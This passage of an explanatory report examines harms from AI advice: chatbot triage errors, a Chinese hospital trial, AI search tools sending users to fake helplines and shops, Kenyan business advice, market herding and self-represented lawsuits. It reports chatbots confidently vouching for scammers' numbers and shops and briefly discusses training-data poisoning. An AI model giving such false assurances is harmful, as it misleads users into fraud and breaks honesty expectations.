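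The 52% comes from 64 replies about two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in 28 of 32 replies about asthma and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. In one asthma case, it correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then reasoned that this didn't prove immediate danger. These errors occurred only in the two emergencies that were still developing, and there were none in 128 replies about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery.

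Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that irrelevant details could change the response. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13.3% of replies when the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. A crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 replies to a patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none when the same patient's message also included normal blood test results.

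The 52% has not held up as a general figure. ChatGPT Health had to answer with a single letter and could not ask questions, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, gave the 60 basic cases to six other leading models in several formats. Their results for the same four written emergencies were:

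| Format | Replies scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original case, answer by letter | 17% |
| Case rewritten as a patient's message, answer by letter | 21% |
| Case rewritten as a patient's message, free answer | 50% |

Free answers look worst here partly because of the scoring. Every free answer counted as a miss had told the patient to see someone the same day, but the scale had no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". In 60% of the free answers, the advice to go to an emergency department also depended on something the patient should check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard this as ordinary behaviour for a chatbot when the user is expected to reply. It may be, but it relies on the user to do the check and report back, and the Oxford participants often failed to pass on much simpler information.

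Models differed in a test with breathing-related questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 replies to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. All of these tests used written cases, not real patients. They measure whether newer models judge urgency well when they have the facts, but not whether the models have become better at getting those facts from a worried person.

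### A chatbot before the appointment

Few experiments have followed real patients from a chatbot to a doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, between 2 June and 3 July 2025. Many of the patients were farmers, most probably had little experience with AI, and a typical appointment lasted nine minutes.

The researchers randomly chose which patients booking online with one of 117 doctors would receive a link to a medical chatbot, usually about a day before the visit. A start-up had adapted the chatbot from a general-purpose language model. The comparison covers 5,828 completed visits with access to the chatbot and 5,838 without. Another 62 doctors saw only patients without access, so the researchers could check whether seeing some patients with access changed how doctors treated everyone. The researchers did not tell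 the doctors about the experiment. They linked the chatbot's usage logs to the hospital's records of prescriptions, tests and return visits to see what happened after the conversation.

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Those who used it were more often young, male and employed. The table shows the effect of having access to the chatbot, followed by the estimated effect on the patients who used it.

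| Share of visits with | Average | Effect of access (points) | Effect of use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescribed medicine | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| A diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| A return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The effects on prescribing and testing overall are statistically solid, but the fall in return visits could be due to chance. Total spending did not detectably change.

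### How 4.6 points becomes 27

To measure the chatbot's effect on its users, Chen and colleagues took the difference between the two groups that chance had created and attributed all of it to the people who used the chatbot. Simply comparing users with everyone else would have been misleading, because younger people in work may need fewer medicines anyway.

Suppose that 1,000 visits come with access. Patients use the chatbot before 171 of them and ignore it before the other 829. A drop of 4.6 percentage points means that 46 fewer visits end in a prescription. If the link made no difference to anyone who ignored it, all 46 must be among the 171:

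effect of use = effect of access ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be from 19 to 34. The estimate of 27 applies to the kind of patient who uses a chatbot when a hospital offers one, and the other 83% might have responded differently. It also depends on the assumption about people who ignored the link. The hospital sent patients with access a separate message encouraging them to use the tool before their visit, and if that message alone led some of them to prepare differently, the estimate is too high.

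Even the lower end of that range is large for such short conversations. The matched logs contain 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, so at least three-quarters of the users sent only one message.

The doctors' behavior helps explain how so little could have such a large effect. Of the users who answered a survey after their visit, 81% said they had told the doctor about the chatbot. Among patients whose doctors regarded what patients learn elsewhere as "very helpful", access to the chatbot reduced prescriptions by about 10 points and increased testing by about 9. Among the other doctors' patients, prescriptions fell by 3.5 points and testing hardly changed. Doctors could stop bad advice, but here the more receptive ones let the chatbot's advice, good or bad, influence their decisions. Some may also have ordered tests to protect themselves against a patient who seemed well informed, though that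 would probably have increased testing among the less receptive doctors' patients too.

The effect was limited to the patients who had access. Their doctors gave other patients the usual care, and after the experiment ended, those doctors practiced no differently from their colleagues. From October to December, patients who had previously had access were as likely as other patients to receive a prescription. Their visits were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, but this could be chance.

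### Why the answers favoured tests over medicines

The changes in care matched the advice. When the chatbot mentioned a diagnostic test, it recommended the test without any caution 94.5% of the time. It did the same for antibiotics 7.8% of the time and for traditional Chinese medicine 3.8% of the time. The chatbot usually brought up medicines and tests itself. Patients mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages and tests in 9%, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies.

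Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to legal risk. If a chatbot recommends a drug and the patient has a bad reaction, someone may blame the developer. An unnecessary test costs the patient or the health system money but costs the developer nothing. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one aim for its models' behaviour. On this reading, developers' caution about lawsuits affects what doctors prescribe.

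The researchers also sent the patients' first messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Responses from all six favoured tests, but they varied more on medicines. Depending on the model, between 10% and 56% of mentions of medicines were recommendations without any caution. Chen and colleagues argue that this range must reflect design choices, since the medical evidence is the same for every model.

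This shows that design matters, but not that fear of lawsuits is the reason. Caution about antibiotics is also good medicine, especially from a chatbot that can't examine anyone. Some of the variation comes from phrasing. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, and the researchers counted this as a recommendation without caution. More importantly, the experiment varied whether patients had a chatbot, but not how cautious the chatbot was. Patients with a chatbot may have been better prepared or more confident about questioning a doctor, which could account for part of the result. To isolate the effect of caution, researchers would need to give some patients a cautious chatbot and others a more neutral one.

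### Is the result better care or worse?

The hospital's records don't show whether care got better or worse overall, and Chen and colleagues decline to judge. Doctors in China have long prescribed too many antibiotics, so a fall in prescriptions is probably good for many patients, but some who needed antibiotics may not have received them. Extra tests can find a disease early or waste a patient's money, and the study didn't measure which happened more often.

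Return visits are the only sign of what happened to patients' health, and they are a poor one. Patients who come back less often may be in better health, but they may also have gone to a different hospital or decided that a long journey wasn't worth it.

The patient survey suggests that access to the chatbot may make patients less willing to follow their doctor's advice, which bears on the allegation about Winters's rehabilitation. Among patients with access, 84.5% intended to follow the advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Patients with access were also slightly less satisfied with the visit. However, only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the hospital's records show that patients with access were just as likely as the others to keep their appointments, buy the medicines their doctors prescribed and complete their tests.

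There were also signs of benefit. Of the doctors who saw patients with access to the chatbot, 24.8% said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of the other doctors. Only 171 doctors answered, so this difference is uncertain. Among users who rated the chatbot, 84% found it very helpful.

Hospitals can also build AI into their own procedures. Chen and colleagues describe two randomised trials of this. In one (Tao and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot took the patient's history and suggested diagnoses and tests before a specialist appointment, which shortened the appointment and improved coordination between doctors. In the other (Wan and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot helped nurses at a hospital reception desk, and patients were more satisfied. Both tools supported hospital staff, whereas Winters and Nelson consulted ChatGPT on their own.

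Like the British trial of personal advice, these trials were too small to detect rare injuries. Reuters cites an OpenAI report that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If the answers seriously injured one in a million of them, that would be 40 people a day, or about 14,600 a year. The trials would also miss equally rare cases in which a chatbot saved someone's life.

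## How does AI advice send people to fraudsters?

AI advice sometimes leads people to someone who means them harm, though nobody set out to hurt Scott Winters or Sam Nelson. The AI may contribute as little as a phone number, a link or the word "yes".

The fraud usually starts when a criminal publishes a phone number online as a company's helpline, or builds an online shop that looks like a well-known brand's. An AI search tool, which looks up web pages and writes an answer from them, then gives the user that number or shop, often as the only answer. The user calls or pays. The bank is the last intermediary, and it receives what looks like an ordinary instruction from its own customer. This is called an authorised payment because the victim made it personally, though deceived. Who bears the loss depends on the country and the method of payment.

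The transcript of such a conversation would look harmless. Someone asks for a cruise line's phone number and receives one, and the company behind the AI can't tell anything is wrong unless it already knows the number is false.

### Fake support numbers

In 2025 Alex Rivlin needed to book a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's phone number in the company's app, so he searched Google. According to The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he called a number from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with some search results.

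The man who answered knew the shuttles' prices and pickup locations, and he explained the fees that Rivlin questioned. He offered to waive the shuttle fees, and Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. Rivlin became suspicious when he saw an unfamiliar company name on the charge. Two bogus charges appeared the next day, and he cancelled the card and got them reversed. It is unclear whether they included the $768.

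The Washington Post found that Google and ChatGPT were giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Google replied that its results work well for common searches. It said it had acted on several of the numbers and was working on "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said many of the web pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to be gone, but its information can take time to update. People may therefore keep getting a false number after the page that listed it has disappeared.

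Unlike Royal Caribbean, the Indian delivery company Swiggy has no helpline and offers support only by chat. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* retells a 2025 Reddit post about a customer with a missing order who searched for "Swiggy customer care number" and got a number from Google's AI. The person who answered asked the customer to share their screen and accept a request for money through UPI, India's instant-payment system. A friend of the customer wrote the post, which mentions no loss.

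The correct reply to that search was that no such number exists. Models tend to guess when they lack the answer, which makes questions like this risky. If the company has published no number, a criminal's page may also be the only one that seems to answer the question.

### False confirmation

Some people ask an AI system to settle doubts they already have. *Man caught in scam* (Willison, 2024) describes a man who found a suspicious-looking number for Facebook support through Google. He pasted it into Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook Messenger, and asked whether it was a Facebook helpline. Meta AI replied that the number was legitimate and that Meta, which owns Facebook, listed it for support. The number belonged to a scammer, who used the common trick of asking callers to download an app so that he could help them.

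That was an early version of Meta's assistant, but Google's AI later made a similar mistake. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes an email warning the writer's partner that malicious software had infected her Android phone. The writer searched for the sender's address, and the AI Overview called it a legitimate address for Google security alerts. Knowing the feature's reputation for errors, the writer emailed Google's press office, a check few customers could have made. The office confirmed that the address had nothing to do with the company. Google told Consumer NZ that the vast majority of AI Overviews are helpful and factual, and that it uses mistakes to improve them.

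Both frauds relied on the victim installing software. In the email, the criminal urged the partner to install a supposed security program that would have exposed her personal information. Both times, the criminal gave the instruction to install, and the AI vouched for the criminal. A chatbot would be a more direct cause if it passed on harmful computer instructions in its own answer.

False confirmation is especially damaging because it defeats a sensible precaution. The *India Consumer Scam Report 2025*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, found that a growing share of people in India call back on an official number instead of trusting an incoming call or link. That protects them only if they can find the official number. The man who asked Meta AI was also trying to be careful, and he might have remained suspicious without its answer.

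### Fake shops

In June 2026 Ask Silver, a British company with a free scam-checking service, reported that ChatGPT's shopping results included copies of the websites of two retailers, Dunelm (home furnishings) and Russell & Bromley (shoes and bags). According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the copies looked like the real shops and offered discounts of up to 80%. They took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details.

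Russell & Bromley had gone into administration in January, and the clothing chain Next had absorbed it. People were probably still looking for the brand's official website, but, as with Swiggy's phone number, there was no longer one to find. Dunelm still had a website, however, so criminals don't need the real site to be missing.

*'Poisoned' AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, an announcement by National Trading Standards, the consumer-protection body for England and Wales, states that AI recommendations bring scam websites hundreds of visitors a day. The figure comes from Ask Silver's data, but the announcement doesn't explain how Ask Silver counted the visitors or say how many paid.

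AI shopping results can lead people to fake shops. In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, Amanda Caswell, the AI editor of a consumer-technology site, describes ordering a swimsuit and shorts from what she took to be a popular brand's official shop. The items were half the usual price, which didn't strike her as suspicious, and even afterwards she thought the site looked professional and well written. She realised it was a fraud only when nothing arrived and the real company had no record of her order. OpenAI responded that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results, had acted on those it had identified and was improving its safeguards.

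National Trading Standards attributes AI recommendations of the fake shops to "poisoning", in which criminals put malicious documents into the text a model trains on. It cites research showing that a fairly small number of documents can create a hidden weakness in even the largest models. But this research shows only that such an attack is possible, not that anyone used it to promote these shops. Ask Silver itself said only that the model "may" have been poisoned.

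Ordinary web search is a likelier explanation. A site built to exploit a collapse in January would have been only a few months old in June, probably too new to be in the model's training text, but a live search could have found it. A search problem would also be easier to fix, because a company can quickly stop its search tool from using a particular page, while removing something a model has learned is much harder. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd goes further, saying in Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* that AI "can't unlearn bad data".

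### How often the answers contain them

Three companies have tested how often AI answers contain bad links or phone numbers. Podqi's test, which The Verge reported in November 2026, covered shops. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) covers links to login pages, and Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* covers helplines. All three sell services to businesses that worry about how they appear online.

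| Test | Questions | What counted | Result | What the tester sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podqi | Where to buy 151 brands, and what regional sites they have (6,795 answers) | Any mention of an impostor shop, a suspected seller of counterfeits or an abandoned web address | 9% of answers | Protection against counterfeits |
| Netcraft | How to reach the login pages of large banks and retailers (2,905 answers) | A link to a live page under an attacker's control | 1.7% of answers | Detection and removal of fraudulent sites |
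| Seer Interactive | 178 requests for a company's phone number, put to seven AI systems | A number missing from the company's customer-service pages | 36% | Help with appearing in AI answers |

Podqi questioned three AI services in September 2026. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the AI recommended buying from the risky site in 57% of the answers that included one. It listed the site without comment in another 34% and warned against it in 9%. Risky sites appeared in an average of 9% of answers across the three services, and 57% of that is about 5%, so roughly one answer in 20 recommended a risky site.

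ChatGPT warned shoppers in 24% of its answers with risky sites, more often than Perplexity or Gemini. If each service supplied about a third of these answers, ChatGPT must have given most of the warnings, and Perplexity and Gemini together warned shoppers in only about 3% of theirs. Gemini showed risky sites least often, but a shopper who saw one there was unlikely to see a warning.

Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that AI systems gave risky addresses in 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional sites. They sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for others. This fits Google's remark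 about rarer queries, since a small brand has fewer genuine pages that could appear instead of a false one.

Podqi's definition of risk was broad. It included abandoned web addresses, which can't be used to take anyone's money today but which a criminal could acquire later. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of testing, which may have been because the services improved or because some of the sites went offline. Google and OpenAI said they continue to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests but acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

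Netcraft's figure is much lower partly because it counted only live pages under an attacker's control. It also asked about some of the world's largest banks and retailers, which have prominent official sites. Its June 2026 test collected 20,706 links, about seven per answer, of which 0.28% (about 58) were malicious. The risk also depends on where a malicious link appears in an answer, because people don't pick links at random. In one answer from Microsoft's Copilot, the first link led to a fake login page for the American bank Wells Fargo.

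A year earlier, Netcraft had found that 34% of the sites in AI answers did not belong to the brand in the question. That figure can't be compared directly with the later 1.7%, because it consisted mainly of unclaimed or inactive addresses. Techlicious also points out that the models in the 2025 test may not have been able to check links on the live web, whereas ChatGPT could. The main danger used to be that a criminal would register an address a model had invented. AI search tools now also find pages that criminals are already running.

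### What the phone-number test measured

After a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had given out a scam number for Chase Bank, the agency Seer Interactive asked seven AI systems questions such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?" The systems supplied a number 91% of the time. Only 64% of those numbers matched one on the relevant company's customer-service pages, and the agency called the other 36% incorrect in its headline.

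Many companies have several working numbers, so that claim is too strong. For the hotel group IHG, Google's AI Overview gave one number, another AI answer gave a second, and the company's own site listed different numbers by country. Seer Interactive acknowledges that all of them may reach IHG. The test did not establish how many numbers belonged to fraudsters, and those numbers could be a tiny part of the 36%.

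The agency's ranking of the AI systems seems to use a different measure from the overall rate of 64%. Every system in the ranking scored above that rate, from ChatGPT at 68% to Gemini at 89%.

When an AI system's answer cited a page, the phone number it gave was on that page 93% of the time, so the systems were mostly copying numbers, not inventing them. But 59% of the sources were third-party sites, some of which publish whatever their users submit. An answer with an accurate citation can therefore still give a criminal's number.

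### The same fraud in ordinary search

Fake helplines predate AI answers. Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of Delta Air Lines and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase high in Google's results. She describes an experiment in which search specialists took about 22 minutes to get a bogus number into a prominent position. She also cites a man who lost $100,000 after calling a supposed Coinbase helpline from a Google listing. Google told her it acts quickly against listings that break its rules.

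Swiggy's customers were already finding scammers' numbers through Google before its AI gave one out. *Elderly man tries to call Swiggy call center, loses Rs 3 Lakh* (Chakravarti, 2024) describes a 65-year-old man who searched Google for the company's call centre when his breakfast didn't arrive, and dialled the first number he saw. He lost 35,000 rupees, called again to get it back and reached another scammer. The fraudsters gained remote access to his phone and took a further 250,000 to 300,000 rupees from his credit card, more than $3,000 at the time. Fact Crescendo's *SCAMSPLAINER* (2025) reports that a man near Mumbai lost 480,000 rupees after looking for an airline's helpline.

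Criminals also buy search adverts. Which?'s *Scammers are hiding behind Google's ‘click-to-call’ ads* reports on adverts that impersonate telephone and utility companies and start a call with one tap. Fake shops also appear in ordinary search results. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) traced a search result for a calculator to a driving school's website, which redirected shoppers to a suspicious marketplace.

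A study from Fudan University in China, cited by Netcraft, found that AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search results. It also found that material designed specifically for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. AI search could therefore be safer than ordinary search against older methods but still become more dangerous as criminals adapt.

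### What a single confident answer changes

Users can compare the results on a search page. When Ovide found the false Delta and Coinbase numbers, the correct ones were at the top of the page, and the false ones had odd fonts and, below them, the address of an unrelated website. An AI answer can give the same false number in a clean sentence without those signs. Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio describes this in Security Boulevard as laundering misinformation into authoritative answers.

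An AI's answer can also add assurances that no web page gave, such as Perplexity's guarantee about the Stüssy shop and Meta AI's claim that Meta listed the scammer's number. An ordinary search engine would have returned links for the man to judge, but Meta AI answered his question with a yes.

Asking an AI again is a poor way to check whether a company it recommends is real. For ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026), the marketing agency Fractl tested AI models with a company it had made up, and in some tests the models recommended it every time. When Fractl asked the same question twice, about half of the suggested brands changed. A second answer could therefore repeat a fake company and leave out a real one.

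People may therefore be more likely to call a false number from an AI answer than the same number from a list of search results, but none of these tests compared the two. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to see the number in one format or the other, then count how many in each group would call it.

### How many people lose money

Nobody knows how many people lose money this way. An estimate would need five quantities:

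total loss = questions asked × share of answers with a fraudulent contact × share of those users who call or buy × share of callers and buyers who lose money × average loss

The tests provide evidence only about the second, and they used questions the testers wrote. Real users may ask more often about famous brands, which would lower the rate, or about obscure ones, which would raise it. As for the third, people who ask for a phone number usually intend to call it, so uptake is probably high. The cases of Rivlin and Caswell show that people familiar with technology can still end up paying, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate. The Uswitch survey counted people who had lost money after wrong AI advice, but it didn't separate fraud from other losses.

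Official reports don't reliably show whether an AI answer led the victim to the fraudster either. Only 14% of the Indian consumers in GSMA's survey did not report a scam. The others reported to online platforms (46%), banks or payment apps (40%), the police (37%) and phone or internet companies (33%), and some told more than one of them. Each organisation sees only some of the cases. Unless it asks where the victim found the number or the shop, its records will show a fake helpline or a missing parcel but won't connect the loss to an AI answer.

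## What happens when AI advice reaches businesses, markets, courts and other people?

Someone who calls a false helpline on an AI's advice usually loses their own money, but other AI advice can also harm people who never saw it. If a shopkeeper follows a bad suggestion, the staff may lose wages, and if someone files a hopeless lawsuit, the other side still has to pay a lawyer. In the hospital trial by Chen and colleagues, other patients were unaffected, but a user who sues or quarrels acts directly on someone else.

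### Advice that hurt the weaker businesses

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly gave 322 of them access to a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The others received ordinary business guides, which almost nobody mentioned using. The assistant answered most questions with three to five suggestions, so its users received nearly 24 suggestions each on average. Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys.

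On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But businesses that earned less than the median before the trial did about 8% worse with it than without it, while those above the median did about 15% better. The loss is more certain than the gain, because the plausible range for the gain just includes zero. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that the stronger businesses "may have" gained.

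Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and received similar answers. A program that Otis and colleagues trained to identify an owner's group from their messages did no better than chance. The groups differed in which suggestions they carried out. Among weaker businesses without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often described changes that fitted their own business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café.

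A discount can do a lot of damage to a small shop. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and cuts its price from 100 to 90, its profit per item halves, so it must sell twice as many to earn the same profit. A shop that buys the item for 40 shillings and makes the same cut needs to sell only 20% more. Advice to offer a discount can therefore be sensible for one owner and ruinous for another, and a chatbot can't tell which unless the owner mentions the margin or the chatbot asks about it.

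This explanation is plausible but unproven. The trial randomised access to the assistant, not price cuts, and the researchers looked for the reason only after seeing the results. Still, it may explain why earlier workplace experiments found the opposite, with weaker workers gaining most from AI. Those workers had a set task, such as writing a press release. The Kenyan owners, however, had to choose from two dozen suggestions, and knowing which to ignore is part of being good at business.

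GPT-4 is now several generations old, and researchers have since mostly studied other questions. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined registrations of 12.8 million new firms in China and found that more small and first-time owners started businesses after ChatGPT's release, especially in regions with more AI expertise. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) also found more people starting alone, though teams kept their advantage among the best products. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who didn't, but only 52 students took part, and a better plan may not lead to higher profits. If AI advice now brings more inexperienced people into business, there may be more owners like those who lost money in Kenya.

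### One recommendation, thousands of buyers

A Kenyan shop's discount mainly affects that shop and its neighbours. In a stock market, the same suggestion to thousands of people can change the price for everyone. Suppose that a small company's shares trade at $10, and that the following shares are for sale:

| Price | Shares for sale | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 20,000 | $200,000 |
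| $10.50 | 30,000 | $315,000 |
| $11.00 | 50,000 | $550,000 |

One investor asks a chatbot where to invest $200, gets the company's name and buys 20 shares at $10. The price doesn't move. Now suppose 5,000 investors ask the same question on the same morning, get the same answer and order 20 shares each. Together they want 100,000 shares, so they buy all the shares in the table and push the price up to $11. They pay an average of $10.65 per share. If the buying stops and the price returns to $10, they have lost $65,000 in total, or $13 each.

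The problem appears only when someone counts the recommendations across conversations. A person reading just one of them would find nothing wrong, since the company may be sound, $10 may be a fair price and $200 is a modest sum. If the chatbot had spread its recommendations over 500 companies, each would have had ten buyers wanting 200 shares in total, and no price would have moved. The rise to $11 can also make the advice look right for a while. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, warns that many models trading on the same false signal can move prices and make the signal seem valid.

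The example assumes that everyone gets the same answer. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates how close the real situation comes to that, using a formula for how many independent investors a crowd of AI users amounts to:

independent investors = 1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

H measures how concentrated the chatbot market is, and equals 1 if a single company has every user. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives an H of 0.66. ρ is the share of the models' judgement common to all of them, which Kohli sets at 0.48. h is the share of the advice that reflects the client's own circumstances, and is set at 0.4. The result is 1 ÷ [0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)], or about 2. However many clients there are, their combined buying and selling would swing as much as if about two people with independent opinions controlled all the money.

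Even with a huge number of equally popular providers, the figure would rise only to 3.5, because the models have so many views in common. But the result is sensitive to h. If personal circumstances made up 80% of the advice instead of 40%, the formula would give about six. In Kohli's simulated market, shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, which caused crowding in particular shares, as in the example, but did not lower prices across the whole market. Market-wide falls came from rules that sell automatically when prices drop. These rules matter once assistants trade by themselves.

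### What happened to trading when ChatGPT went down

ChatGPT sometimes stops working because of a software bug or a power failure at a data centre. These failures are unrelated to share prices, so researchers can compare trading during an outage with trading at other times and attribute the difference to the loss of ChatGPT.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines trading during eight ChatGPT outages that occurred in US trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 6% according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* and roughly 10% according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, both articles from the researchers' university. The decline did not start until about 30 minutes into an outage, and it was sharper for companies with news that day. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT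 to digest information, not to place orders.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that the effect was good on balance, because trading with AI help made share prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. Cheng told Lee that this might change if nearly everyone relied on one tool, since there would then "only be one voice in the market".

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines how private investors traded during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It covers 2,340 US shares and compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages. Indirect measures of disagreement between investors rose, and different shares moved less closely together. Price swings shared by the whole market shrank by 27.5%, while swings specific to one company shrank by 12.1%. The paper concludes that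 ChatGPT makes private investors think and trade alike, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

That conclusion goes further than his data support. He had no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT, what it answered or which investors used it. If ChatGPT were making investors trade alike, their trading should also be more lopsided when it is working, with far more buying than selling or the reverse. That imbalance did not detectably change in size during outages, although it fluctuated more. He also found that prices tended to fall after heavy selling and then recover within days, as they would after an overreaction. This pattern seemed weaker during outages, but many of those differences could be due to chance.

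Studies disagree about whether ChatGPT makes markets more efficient. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, a sign of a less efficient market. A study of ChatGPT outages found that the gap narrowed. Both could be true, since a ban lasting weeks may deprive professional analysts of a tool, while an outage lasting an hour or two interrupts impulsive trades. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* offers another possible explanation. In its model, AI use first makes prices more accurate, then makes them less accurate as more people adopt it and their errors coincide. Its own outage data show that prices absorbed information more slowly without ChatGPT, which would mean that AI use is still making prices more accurate.

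Outages are also becoming less useful for measuring AI's influence. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of 5,868 outages across 30 AI providers, uses them to study cryptocurrency trading. During outages people released less new trading code, but bots already running carried on. An outage in 2023 removed much of AI's influence for an hour or two, whereas one today removes less because programs that AI wrote earlier keep trading and investors can switch to a rival chatbot.

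### What regulators have found

Financial regulators have so far published more warnings than findings about AI advice. Chong lists five bodies that warned of AI-induced herding between 2023 and 2025: the European Securities and Markets Authority, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England. He says the Financial Stability Board cited the study by Cheng and colleagues as an example of how to measure AI's effect on prices.

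In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for share recommendations and found recurring mistakes, including financial misconceptions and reliance on outdated information. Errors that recur across chatbots are more worrying for a market than random ones, because investors who use different services could still make the same mistake.

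None of these studies identifies a share that rose or fell because chatbots recommended it, so any such effect remains conjecture, as does the idea that chatbots' advice could start a crash. The most alarming figure comes from Kohli's simulation, in which AI assistants managing 10% of the market deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. The simulation assumes that the assistants carry out the trades, but most people who ask a chatbot about shares still place the trades themselves.

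### More people in court without a lawyer

The effects of AI advice are easier to study in courts than in markets, because lawsuits leave documents. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in US federal courts. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for many years, but reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The rise was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents and did not appear in more complex ones.

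*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the share of cases that were self-represented in the 89 main federal districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022. By 2025, the number of self-represented cases was 62% higher than in 2019, while the number with lawyers on both sides was 3% lower. There were 41,377 self-represented cases in 2025. At the old average share of 10.7%, there would have been about 24,600, or nearly 17,000 fewer.

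How many of those cases exist because of AI is disputed. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) through software that detects AI-written text. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives the results:

| Year of complaint | Share flagged as containing AI text |
|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 18% |

Such detectors make mistakes, but this one flagged almost nothing written before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms can't explain the rise. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used a different method and found a similar figure. After adjusting for false alarms, 13.9% of recent complaints not written on standard court forms showed signs of AI drafting.

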